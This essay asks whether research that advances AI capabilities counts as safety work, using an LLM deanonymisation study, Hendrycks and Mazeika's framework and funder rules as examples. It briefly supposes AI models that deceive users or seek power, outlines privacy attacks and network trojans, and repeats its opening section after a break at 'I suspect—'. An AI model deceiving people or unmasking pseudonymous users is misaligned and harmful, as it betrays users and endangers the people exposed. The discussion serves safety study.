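# Whether research that advances AI capabilities can count as safety work

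## What the question asks and the terms it uses

AI safety research is research meant to reduce the harm that AI systems do or could do. Some of it also makes AI systems more capable, or teaches people to do more with the systems they already have, and researchers disagree about whether such work should count as safety research. The disagreement is partly about definitions, but the label also affects grants, careers and publication decisions to some degree. Privacy research illustrates the problem, because a single experiment can expose a danger and also show how to cause it.

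The running example is *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, early 2026). The paper showed that a large language model (LLM) with web search can often identify the real person behind a pseudonymous account, using only what the account has posted. The researchers present this as a warning that people should stop relying on pseudonyms and that platforms and AI companies should respond. They also explain each stage of the attack, though they withheld their code and processed data. The question is whether this counts as safety work, given that the paper is useful both to someone who runs a forum for abuse survivors and to a stalker.

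### Capabilities, safety and side effects

General capabilities are abilities useful across most tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give as examples a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its reasoning on typical problems and its ability to make a sequence of decisions in typical environments. They say "typical" because no ability can be literally universal. The no free lunch theorem states that no learning method beats any other on average over every problem that can be defined mathematically. People use the term to mean ability that carries over from one ordinary task to the next.

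By this definition, the deanonymisation study did not raise general capabilities, at least not directly. The team used existing models through public interfaces, without training a new one or improving how well the models reason. The study added to human knowledge of one thing those models can do. A critic who says that it "advances capabilities" must therefore mean that it gives people a specific, harmful capability, which is a different complaint from the one usually made about, say, a better training method.

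Safety research is harder to pin down, and where its border lies is part of the dispute. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide it into four areas. Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring research detects hazards such as misuse or hidden behaviour in a model. Alignment research makes the model itself less hazardous, for instance less prone to dishonesty or to seeking power, and research on systemic safety deals with the surroundings, including malicious applications of AI. They connect these areas to a rough formula from risk analysis:

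Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. A chemical plant can use less dangerous substances (lower hazard), stand further from the town (lower exposure) or give its workers protective clothing (lower vulnerability). With deanonymisation, a model that refuses to profile strangers lowers the hazard, a forum that stops bulk downloads of its archive lowers exposure, and a user who strips identifying details from her posts lowers her vulnerability.

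*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divides the field differently, with headings for risk assessment, methods used while developing a system, and control after deployment. Risk assessment there means understanding how severe and how likely a potential harm is, so measuring how well an attack works fits fairly easily under that heading.

How bad a harm has to be before it concerns "safety" is a separate matter. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, place leaks of personal data at the individual end of a range that runs up to existential risks, meaning those from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Hendrycks and Mazeika write mainly about that far end. A reader who keeps the word "safety" for existential risk will doubt that privacy research belongs, whatever its side effects. I suspect—

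## What the question asks and the terms it uses

AI safety research is research meant to reduce the harm that AI systems do or could do. Some of it also makes AI systems more capable, or teaches people to do more with the systems they already have, and researchers disagree about whether such work should count as safety research. They disagree partly about what the term means and partly about the consequences of using it, since grants, careers and publication decisions all depend on the label to some degree. In privacy research, for example, a single experiment can expose a danger and show people how to cause it.

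The running example is a paper from early 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, by Lermen, Swanson and colleagues. They showed that a large language model (LLM) with web search can often identify the person behind a pseudonymous account from its posts. They present this as a warning that people should stop relying on pseudonyms and that platforms and AI companies should respond. They also explain each stage of the attack, though they withheld their code and processed data. The question is whether this counts as safety work, since the paper contains information that someone running a forum for abuse survivors needs but that a stalker could also use.

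### Capabilities, safety and side effects

General capabilities are abilities useful across most tasks. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) give as examples a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its reasoning on typical problems and its ability to make a sequence of decisions in typical environments. They say "typical" because, by the no free lunch theorem, no learning method beats any other on average over every problem that one could define mathematically. Since no ability can be literally universal, people use "general" to mean that an ability carries over from one ordinary task to another.

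By this definition, the deanonymisation study did not raise general capabilities, at least not directly. The team used existing models through public interfaces and trained no new ones, so the models reason no better than before. The study added to human knowledge of one thing the models can do. A critic who says that it "advances capabilities" must therefore mean that it gives people a specific, harmful capability, which is a different complaint from one about a better training method.

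Safety research is harder to pin down, and where its border lies is part of the dispute. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide it into four areas. Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring research detects hazards such as misuse or hidden behaviour in a model. Alignment research makes the model itself less hazardous, for instance less prone to dishonesty or to seeking power, and research on systemic safety deals with the surroundings, including malicious applications of AI. They connect these areas to a rough formula from risk analysis:

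Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. A chemical plant can use less dangerous substances (lower hazard), be located further from the town (lower exposure) or give its workers protective clothing (lower vulnerability). The same terms apply to deanonymisation, where a model that refuses to profile strangers lowers the hazard, a forum that stops bulk downloads of its archive lowers exposure, and a user who strips identifying details from her posts lowers her vulnerability.

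*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divides the field differently, into risk assessment, methods used while developing a system, and control after deployment. Risk assessment there means understanding the severity and likelihood of a potential harm. Measuring how well an attack works fits fairly easily under that heading.

How severe a harm must be to concern "safety" is a separate question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) places leaks of personal data at the individual end of a range that extends to existential risks, meaning those from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Hendrycks and Mazeika write mainly about existential risks. A reader who reserves "safety" for existential risk will doubt that privacy research counts as safety work, whatever its side effects. Some disputes over privacy attacks may therefore be about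 the severity of the harm and not about capabilities.

A capabilities externality is an increase in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of work on a safety goal. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain it with three imaginary models. A researcher starts with model A and wants a better score on some safety measure. Models B and C both have the better score, but B is otherwise no more capable than A, while C is also more capable in general. C's gain in general capabilities is the externality. They do not call this gain bad in itself. The textbook section *Safety and General Capabilities* gives an example of how such a gain can both help and harm safety: a more capable language model is better at avoiding harmful answers, but it may also become better at deceiving people. C could still be safer than B, but its overall effect is harder to judge. The safety-capabilities balance is how far safety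 has advanced relative to general capabilities.

The counterfactual effect of a piece of research is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Lermen and colleagues rely on this idea when they defend publishing their paper. They argue that because the models are already on the market, a moderately skilled attacker could carry out the same attack without it. But others could also have issued the paper's warning, and one researcher already had. Lermen and colleagues report that Tianshi Li re-identified several scientists from redacted interview transcripts shortly before their study. By this reasoning, the credit and blame due to the later study are both limited to what it added.

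### Privacy attacks and privacy defences

A language model's training data is the text from which it learns to predict the next word or word fragment. Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models*, describe the usual sequence. Developers first train the model on a large, mostly public collection (about 45 terabytes of text for GPT-3, an OpenAI model of 2020), then fine-tune it on a smaller set for a particular job. The smaller set is more likely to be private and might include medical records or a company's correspondence.

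A privacy attack is a method of recovering or inferring personal or confidential information, either from a model or with a model's help. Four kinds matter here.

- Membership inference decides whether a given record was in the training data. In a common version the attacker compares two models. If the target model gives a passage a high probability and a second model, trained on similar texts, gives it a low one, the target has probably met the passage before. With a model trained on hospital records, that alone can reveal something about a patient.
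- Data extraction recovers the text itself. It depends on memorisation, a model's retention of particular training examples. Smith and colleagues cite work in which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, reproduced training passages more than 1,000 words long.
- Attribute inference works out a sensitive fact about someone. Smith and colleagues use the term for facts about the training texts. Other researchers apply it to a different procedure, in which the attacker hands a model somebody's public posts and asks for the writer's age, home town or income.
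- Deanonymisation links an anonymous or pseudonymous account or record to a real person. Lermen and colleagues break it into two steps, profiling the person and then matching the profile to a known identity, so attribute inference supplies the first half.

Official lists of attacks also include those that target the model as property. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), lists model extraction, which means copying a model by using its answers, alongside membership inference and data reconstruction.

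For this question, it is more useful to distinguish between information that leaks out of a model and attacks that people carry out with one. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Data Privacy* that researchers have concentrated on leaks and neglected the rest. Progress in AI affects the two differently. According to Smith and colleagues, memorisation grows with model size, so leaks can get worse as models grow, but the information at risk is limited to what was in the training data. Attacks such as profiling a stranger from her posts require no leak, but they do require a model with strong general capabilities in reading, searching and reasoning.

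A privacy defence is a method that limits what such attacks can recover. Smith and colleagues group defences by whether they act before, during or after training. Developers can remove duplicates and personal details from the data beforehand, or filter the model's answers afterwards. The best-known defence during training is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that one record can change the output of training only slightly. Du and colleagues note that it can make the model less useful. It also doesn't protect the pseudonymous poster, whose words any model can read on the open web. For her, Lermen and colleagues suggest limits on bulk access to user data, along with monitoring and refusals by model providers. They are not hopeful about monitoring, because their attack consists of summarising, searching and ranking, each of which looks like ordinary use.

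### Three questions that people run together

Arguments over a study like this one tend to go wrong because the people arguing are answering different questions.

To claim that research makes AI systems, or the people who live with them, safer, someone has to name how it does so. For example, a forum might restrict downloads because of the paper, or an AI company might train its model to refuse the kind of requests the paper warns about. If nobody changes anything in response, the paper's warning may be true and still have protected no one.

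Does the work make people safer by more than it raises risk? Answering this requires examining the harms as closely as the benefits. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that a better score on a safety measure improves safety if all else is equal, but that often all else is not equal. A researcher can honestly report a real protective gain from work that leaves the world slightly worse off. The comparison should also consider the work's counterfactual effect on both the benefits and the harms.

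The question is whether research that advances AI capabilities deserves the label and the funding of safety research, which its net benefit does not decide. A cheaper battery may do a great deal of good, but nobody would pay for it out of a safety budget. A project that tries to detect deception in models is plainly safety research, even if it fails and protects no one. A funder also has to ask who else would pay for the work. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that work on general capabilities is "obviously not neglected", so a safety grant would add little there even where such work helps.

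Confusing these questions can lead to bad inferences. Someone who says "This is safety research, so publishing it is fine" is judging the work's effects by its aim. Another mistake is to say "This raised capabilities, so it was never safety research", which follows only if the label should depend on the balance of the work's effects. Some people hold that premise, but it needs its own argument, because "safety research" ordinarily refers to what the work is for.

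### Differential technological development

The idea of judging research by its balance of protection and danger predates the current debate about AI. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*, he offered it as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. He reasoned that people evade bans on commercially attractive technologies, and that for some technologies a single violation could be fatal, but that societies can still influence the order in which technologies arrive. For example, they can try to have vaccines and sensors before anyone has the corresponding biological weapon.

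The principle is easy to accept but hard to apply, because thoughtful people disagree about what counts as protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives several examples. A missile shield looks defensive, but the country behind it might feel freer to strike first. Some well-informed people have told Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, and others that they are obviously offensive. Bostrom's own 2002 paper recommended getting superintelligence early because it would help against other risks, such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call that work protective.

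Bostrom also listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, and the tool in the running example, which unmasks pseudonymous accounts, is a surveillance tool. Someone who worries mostly about terrorists with engineered viruses could count it as protective, while to a dissident the tool is itself the danger. The principle does not settle which of them is right, because applying it already requires a view about which risks matter most.

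Defensive acceleration, a more recent version of the idea, emphasizes building protective technologies faster. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) objects to relying on it because defence would have to work in every relevant domain, against every weapon of mass destruction, which is a lot to expect. The paper still concludes that defensive acceleration may avert some risks.

### Why the label matters

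The definition matters partly because it affects funding. Nielsen observes that funders increasingly base decisions on whether work counts as differential technological development, and he fears that a poor definition could lead them to fund work that creates new problems. He advises having independent people regularly reassess the classification, since the character of a line of work can change as the technology around it changes.

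The label also affects careers, because a young researcher who trusts it may take a job she would otherwise have refused. *Anonymous advice* (Hilton, 2023), published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, collects answers from 11 unnamed experts on whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that also advance capabilities. The experts disagreed. One saw considerations of comparable size on both sides, while another answered that nobody at present had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most tasks) from destroying the world. The forum post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* criticises the 80,000 Hours job board for listing positions at OpenAI and Anthropic under "AI Safety" when some of them looked like lobbying or engineering support.

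The safety label affects what authors have to justify when they publish. Lermen and colleagues include an ethics statement that weighs harms against benefits, and Hendrycks and Mazeika propose the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire in which authors assess how their paper affects existential risk and the balance between safety and capabilities. The label also matters for public trust, because if companies can present any gain in capabilities as a gain in safety, which critics call safetywashing, people outside the field lose a way to tell how well they are protected.

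### The main positions

Hendrycks and Mazeika hold that safety research should improve safety by more than it improves general capabilities, and preferably not affect general capabilities at all. Supporters of safety via capabilities hold that making AI more capable is part of making it safe, so work that advances both is legitimate safety work. Others reject the division between safety and capabilities research and want to judge each project by its consequences. Supporters of publishing attack research say that people cannot protect themselves against a method nobody has shown them, while critics answer that publication helps attackers sooner and more reliably than it helps anyone else.

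## The view that safety research must help safety more than capabilities

This view rests on the claim that greater intelligence can make a model safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. To explain why the gains in safety need not outweigh the added danger, Hendrycks and Mazeika use an old distinction from moral philosophy between intellectual virtues, such as knowledge and rigour, and moral virtues, such as honesty and kindness. A person can be brilliant without being honest or kind.

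A better safety score that comes from extra intelligence therefore doesn't show that the model is safer overall. This is why Hendrycks and Mazeika ask safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities or, in the stricter version of their rule, to avoid capabilities externalities. They compare research with what would have happened by default. General capabilities are rising anyway and bring some safety gains with them, so safety research has to add to those gains.

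Invented numbers make the three imaginary models easier to compare. Suppose researchers score models out of 100 for both safety and capability, and existing models usually score ten points lower on safety.

| Model | General capability | Safety score | Usual safety score at that capability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (starting point) | 60 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
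| D | 70 | 68 | 60 | +8 |

B and C have the same safety score, so a paper that reported only that score would make them look equally good. But an ordinary model trained to a capability of 70 would match C's safety score without any safety work. Model D is not in the original comparison. It is safer than its capability would predict, so it improves the balance, but it also has a ten-point capabilities externality. The moderate version of the rule allows D, but the strict version doesn't. Few people would object to B or defend C as safety work, so most of the practical disagreement is about projects like D.

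The rule applies only to safety researchers. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect that humanity will eventually need greater capabilities. They want capabilities researchers to concentrate on the benefits of AI and safety researchers on rare but severe risks. They want the two groups to cooperate much as security engineers do with other software engineers.

### How each kind of progress affects the other

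Some advances in capabilities also improve safety. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large, general dataset before it learns a particular job, makes models both more accurate and more robust. A model with a better internal picture of the world is less likely to cause unintended side effects, and one that plans further ahead might avoid steps it cannot undo. But the same improvements also let a model pursue harder goals, including bad ones. Developers have strong reasons to want these improvements whether or not they help safety.

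Safety research can also advance capabilities, which is more awkward for safety researchers than the reverse. Some of them treat modelling what users prefer as a safety goal, because a system should do what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce answers that they would rate highly. But Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that users prefer smarter models, so training on ratings of summaries or code can simply make a model better at summarising and coding. Search engines and advertisers were already using this sort of feedback for commercial reasons. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose modelling lasting human values instead, such as friendship and knowledge, which carry less information about how to do a task well.

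People disagree about how much RLHF has sped up capabilities research. The forum post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that its commercial importance is limited because imitation learning (training a model to copy good examples) works nearly as well. One commenter replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, was worth about $10 billion of additional investment in capabilities research. Even if that guess is right, some of the effect came from OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT to the public for free, which the research didn't require.

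Truthfulness is also a mixed goal, which Hendrycks and Mazeika divide into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Accuracy means getting things right. Calibration means having the right amount of confidence, so that about 70% of the claims a model makes with 70% confidence are true. Honesty means asserting what the model represents as true. Raising accuracy raises general capabilities, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

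A hospital would presumably pay more for a well-calibrated model, and that revenue would help finance the next model. The definition of general capabilities excludes this indirect effect. Including it seems too strict, because it would count against nearly every safety feature that customers value, but the effect exists whether or not the definition includes it.

### Anomaly detection

Hendrycks and Mazeika test their idea on anomaly detection, or flagging inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. For example, if a system trained to recognise animals received a photograph of a tractor, a good detector would alert the operator before the system confidently misidentified it as an animal.

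They plot how well image models detect anomalies against the models' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal image. Guessing would score 50% and a perfect detector 100%.

Among ordinary models, the two measures rise together, so a researcher can improve detection just by building a more accurate classifier. This is a real counterpart of model C, because the improvement leaves the model no safer than it would be by default. Other methods correspond to model B because they improve detection without substantially raising accuracy. Extended to perfect accuracy, the ordinary trend reaches an AUROC of only about 88%, so people who want very reliable detectors cannot simply wait for better classifiers.

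On this view, researchers should measure how much a method improves a safety goal and whether it can also raise scores that correlate with general capabilities, such as ImageNet accuracy or the reward an agent earns in Atari games.

Anomaly detection is a convenient case because researchers have accepted measures of both safety and capabilities. It shows that the two don't always improve together, for one task in one kind of model. It gives much weaker grounds for expecting the same with deception in language models, where an accepted safety measure is harder to find and safety scores may largely track general ability.

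### Problems with a ratio

Hendrycks and Mazeika speak loosely of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio". OpenAI, which builds frontier models, expressed a similar idea in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). It wrote that safety and capabilities often have to advance together, but that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. Such a ratio is difficult to calculate, however.

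Safety and capabilities are not measured in the same units. Suppose that a project raises AUROC, a safety measure, by four points and ImageNet accuracy, a capabilities measure, by two. The ratio of safety gains to capabilities gains is 2. If the same method raises an agent's Atari score by 300 points, and we use that as the capabilities measure instead, the ratio is about 0.013. Neither ratio means much until somebody makes the difficult judgement of how much each kind of point changes the risk of harm.

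Dividing safety by capability also misclassifies model C in the table. The ratio is 50/60, or 0.83, for A and 60/70, or 0.86, for C, so C appears to improve the balance even though its safety score is only what its capability would predict. Comparing a model with the trend avoids this problem and needs no common unit, but it requires enough existing models to establish a trend. It also measures how surprising a safety score is, not how much risk remains.

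Even with a common unit, a ratio can improve while total risk rises. Suppose that each month a model gets 1,000 requests to unmask pseudonymous people that it is able to carry out, and it refuses 500 of them. Its successor is able to carry out 3,000 and refuses 2,250. The refusal rate rises from 50% to 75%, but the number of people unmasked each month rises from 500 to 750. The successor would have to refuse 2,500 requests, about 83%, to keep that number at 500.

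Another problem is that helping safety somewhat more than capabilities may not be enough if safety is far behind and has a deadline. Suppose that AI becomes a danger to everyone when capability reaches 100, and that people need a safety level of 100 by then. Capability is now at 40 and safety at 10, so safety must gain 90 points while capability gains 60, or 1.5 points for each point of capability. A project then adds 12 points of safety and 10 of capability that nobody else would have added. The ratio of safety to capability rises from 0.25 to 0.44, and the project has helped safety more than capabilities. But safety now has to gain 78 points while capability gains 50, or 1.56 for each point, so the remaining task is slightly harder. Nobody knows the real figures, or whether one number can describe safety.

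A ratio can also be too harsh on projects with a small capabilities externality. A project with no externality has an infinite ratio, however little good it does, so a funder who ranked projects by ratio would prefer a filter that protects ten people to one that protects a million but makes the model slightly better at reading. Subtracting the estimated harm from the estimated benefit would give a more sensible ranking, although it requires the same judgement about how to compare harm with benefit.

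The ratio of safety gains to capability gains can't be used to judge the deanonymisation study by Lermen and colleagues. The study did not advance general capabilities, and describing an attack doesn't by itself raise any model's safety score, so the ratio is zero divided by zero. The strict rule would allow the study because it has no capabilities externality, without anyone having to consider that a stalker might read it. The formula that multiplies hazard, exposure and vulnerability is a better guide here because it covers the people at risk as well as the model.

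### Why some people still prefer the strict version

If an exact comparison is so difficult, a rule that doesn't need one has some appeal. The forum post *A note about differential technological development* discusses researchers who admit that their work advances capabilities but defend it by pointing to what else it advances. A commenter observes that most of the ways such work could help alignment haven't happened yet. People can therefore argue for almost any conclusion, and they will tend to conclude that their own work does good on balance.

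That is a reason to distrust self-assessment, and a stronger one as a field grows. A careful researcher might correctly pick out the few projects like D that are worth their side effects, but a thousand researchers with careers to build and employers to please will probably approve many that aren't. The rule "avoid raising general capabilities" is cruder, but it is harder for researchers to interpret in their own favor.

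The strict version is prominent in Pragmatic AI Safety, an approach that Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside set out in a series of forum posts for readers already concerned with existential risk. Hendrycks explains there that much of the academic audience for an earlier paper, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), would not have been receptive to a full discussion of that risk. The approach treats privacy as one of many machine-learning problems outside its concern, so a privacy defence could do nothing to advance capabilities and still not be the kind of safety work its followers want to promote.

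Following the strict version means losing whatever good the rejected projects would have done. In the table, a researcher who turns down D gives up eight points of safety beyond the trend to prevent ten points of capability. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on how soon someone else would have added the ten points anyway.

### Three objections, four years later

Hendrycks and Mazeika considered several objections in 2022, when models were far weaker than they are now.

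Some researchers say they must advance capabilities because certain safety problems can only be studied in stronger models. The reply was that many neglected safety problems didn't require such models, that general capabilities already received plenty of attention, and that safety researchers could let the rest of the field build stronger systems and study them later. The reply has held up well. Stronger models arrived, and Lermen and colleagues could study how they affect pseudonymity without having trained any. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. That is evidence for working with such models, which safety researchers can do while leaving others to build them.

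Researchers who wait for others to build more capable models do depend on them for access. Many researchers outside industry cannot run large models because of the cost and difficulty, according to the *Compute Cluster* web page of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that lends them processors for free. Public chat interfaces help with some questions, but they are not enough for studying how dishonesty develops during training.

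The point about neglect also partly favours the critics. If a great many people already work on capabilities, that is a good reason not to spend safety money there. It is also a reason to worry less about a safety project's small side effects, since they would speed up capabilities very little.

Another objection comes from companies that believe they have the best motives and so must stay ahead of less careful competitors. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought it highly doubtful that anyone could reliably sustain a large lead over the whole field. Even with such a lead, they said, a company might reduce risk more by putting the resources into safety research.

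Recent statements from OpenAI give this reply some support. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist hoped companies would voluntarily slow down and wanted mandatory safety rules. In an essay on OpenAI's website that month, the writer expected that the current pace could continue until AI systems increasingly drove their own development, and worried that no one was prepared for the consequences. The writer also promised that OpenAI would unilaterally withhold further scaling if needed. If being among the leaders were enough to manage the danger, there would be less reason to ask for rules that bind everyone.

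A defender of the race could answer that governments listen to OpenAI because it is near the front, and that only a company able to build the next model can choose to hold it back. That answer is partly persuasive, but Kahn also reports that OpenAI was using AI to speed up its own research at the time, so the company was adding to the pace its chief scientist wanted to reduce.

The remaining objection is that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads companies to release models sooner. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika could answer that many companies lacked even a safety research team, so overconfidence was mostly a problem for the future. That answer is much weaker now that companies have safety results they can cite. By late 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were supporting a joint fund for safety research, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety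 Fund Grantees* puts at over $10 million. The tests behind companies' safety results may not justify much confidence. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy warned in 2025 that existing benchmarks for dangerous capabilities were inadequate and that the science of evaluation was too immature for the role people expected it to play.

This means that researchers should be careful about what they let a company claim based on their work, but it doesn't show that safety research does more harm than good. Drivers may go faster because they trust their brakes, but that isn't a reason to give cars worse brakes.

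### Rules that funders have written

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $20 million for AI safety, together with Open Philanthropy and the Good Ventures Foundation. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), provided for about nine grants in each of two years. Smaller grants were for up to $800,000, and larger ones, which required experiments on an actual system, were for up to $1.5 million. This was a lot of money for a small field. A commenter on the forum post announcing the grants compared it with an estimate that the whole world had spent $10–50 million on AI safety in 2020.

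The exclusions included work that increases safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics unrelated to safety", such as accuracy on standard tasks. The announcement, *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, presents this as a ban on research with high capabilities externalities. Another commenter disagreed, reading the clause as excluding only work that makes a system safer by making it more competent on standard tests. On that reading, the clause would still allow a project that improves a model's situational awareness (roughly, its knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances), or one that produces insights into how models work that are more useful for capabilities than for safety.

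The commenter has the better reading. The clause concerns the source of a project's safety benefit, whereas a capabilities externality is a separate effect the project may also have. Of the invented models, NSF clearly excluded C, but a proposal for D could qualify if most of its safety gain came from something other than better standard performance. The clause therefore enforces the idea that safety research should do more for safety than capabilities progress would have done by default, but not the stricter advice to avoid side effects.

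NSF also excluded research on securing AI systems against adversaries, so a defence against membership inference would probably have fallen outside the programme whatever its effect on the model's capabilities. Yet Hendrycks and Mazeika count withstanding adversaries as a central part of safety research. A funder can exclude research from a programme without deciding that it isn't safety work.

The first awards came to $10.9 million. In one project, a Harvard team planned mathematically rigorous methods for deploying AI systems so that they don't stray from their intended behaviour. In another, researchers in Illinois and South Carolina were designing a system for safer learning in autonomous machines. Both projects are directly about assurance, so they easily fit the clause. They show less about how NSF treated doubtful cases, because a list of winners leaves out the rejected proposals.

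The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, applied a stricter rule to projects seeking free use of its processors. As of December 2024, its *New Project Approval Form* ruled out any work that improves general capabilities, including work that improves safety as a result. The form defined general capabilities in almost the same words as the 2022 paper. Model D would fail this test. Read literally, the rule would also exclude a project that improved capabilities only very slightly.

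Other funders have described their programmes by subject. *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025) reports that Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, chose 27 projects for a $10 million programme on the science of AI systems' safety properties. That description leaves open how much a project may also advance capabilities. The aims of the fund the Frontier Model Forum announced include independent evaluations of both capabilities and safety, and Open Philanthropy asked in 2025 for more demanding tests of what frontier models can do. Measuring a capability doesn't in itself increase it, but a good test also gives developers a target to train towards.

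In September 2026 the Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* was inviting proposals for local computing equipment to support both scientific research and safety work. A rule for judging projects is harder to apply to equipment, because the same processors could be used both to test a model for dangerous behaviour and to help train a better one.

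## How researchers judge the tradeoff in their own papers

The people doing a project usually know most about its side effects. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the X-Risk Sheet to get researchers to write down what they know. The first eight of its 15 questions concern a paper's long-term effect on advanced AI, questions 9 to 14 concern the balance between safety and capabilities, and question 15 gives authors space to note doubts. Authors answer some questions in prose and others by ticking a box, and a tick generally counts against the paper.

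Authors tick question 8 if their approach strongly trades off against intelligence, other general capabilities or economic usefulness. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat that as a weakness, because companies under competitive pressure may not adopt such a method unless regulation requires it. Differential privacy might qualify, since it can make a model less useful. Some later questions count against methods that raise capabilities, so a method can lose credit for changing capabilities in either direction. The result least likely to lose credit is something like model B, which is safer but otherwise no more capable than before.

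### Questions 9 to 14

Question 9 is "How does this improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?" The wording presupposes that the paper does, so an author who thinks otherwise has to reject the question. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that a simple way to answer is to argue that the work improves safety and has no appreciable capabilities externalities. They also invite authors to anticipate objections or explain what would change their minds.

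In question 10, authors argue the opposite case by describing a way their work could hasten general capabilities or existential risks. The question is headed "Red Teaming", a term for looking for weaknesses by playing the adversary.

The other four questions have checkboxes. Authors tick question 11 if their work advances a task that people already regarded as part of ordinary capabilities research. Question 12 covers many general goals, including efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness and "similar capabilities". Almost any useful software makes something more efficient, so authors have to decide how large and how general an improvement must be before it counts. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider a tick on question 11 some, but not decisive, evidence against an improved balance, and they give much the same reason for asking question 12.

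Authors tick Question 13 if general cognitive ability or level of education is known to strongly predict how well people perform the task. Humans are the general intelligences we already have, so if smarter people are reliably better at a task, progress on it may involve progress in general intelligence. This inference doesn't always hold for machines. People who are good at mental arithmetic tend to do well on other cognitive tests, but a pocket calculator can do arithmetic without having general intelligence.

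Authors tick Question 14, "Safety via Capabilities", if the gain in safety accompanies or results from progress in other capabilities "or the study of AI". Hendrycks and Mazeika think a tick indicates relatively high capabilities externalities, which could count as evidence against an improved balance, though some people defend safety via capabilities as a strategy. They also repeat their view that safety researchers don't need to advance capabilities themselves.

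The words "or the study of AI" make the question much broader than its title suggests. A paper showing that models sometimes deceive their users advances the study of AI, as does nearly any other good safety paper, so authors who took the words literally would almost always tick the box.

According to the instructions at the top of the sheet, no single answer settles whether a paper helps reduce existential risk. The instructions don't include a method for combining the answers.

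### The example sheets of 2022

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five papers, two of which they had helped to write. One of the others introduced a form of adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small changes chosen by a simulated attacker to fool it. The case for this paper was easy to make because the method lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training considerably more expensive. They therefore ticked question 8 and left questions 11 to 14 empty. Under question 10 they mentioned that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models overall, but they didn't count this against the paper because it was a one-off improvement and somebody else's work.

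The sheet for *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, one of their own papers, required a finer judgement. The paper introduced 25 text adventure games with moral labels on the player's possible actions, so that researchers can check whether an AI agent behaves decently while it plays. To run the experiments in reasonable time, the team modified a popular software library to make GPT-2 generate text more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika disclosed this under question 10 and conceded that it contributes to general capabilities research, but they left question 12 empty because the change was a minor part of the project and other tools already gave similar speedups.

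That is a reasonable argument about the counterfactual effect. But question 12 lists efficiency, and the researchers say their project contributed to it slightly. They evidently took the question to be about contributions that make a difference, though they didn't word it that way.

They made a similar judgement about Outlier Exposure, which improves anomaly detectors by training them on varied unusual inputs. Better anomaly detection might someday improve active learning, in which a model picks the examples most useful for people to label. Because the two fields had so far interacted little, they again left question 12 empty. They also warned that totalitarian governments could use anomaly detection to entrench themselves.

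Neural Cleanse finds and removes trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a network and later activates with a trigger. Hendrycks and Mazeika left questions 11 and 14 blank and argued that the method is too specialised to improve general capabilities. Under question 10, they worried that reliable trojan detection could make armed forces trust AI more and so increase the risk of AI weapons. But they thought armed forces would have strong incentives to build such weapons anyway, and that making AI harder to hijack mattered more.

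The remaining paper is a mathematical study of why AI agents tend to seek power. The people who designed question 10 answered it with "N/A" in their example for this paper. The question is meant to make authors argue against their own work, so it isn't encouraging that its designers skipped it.

### Sheets in later papers

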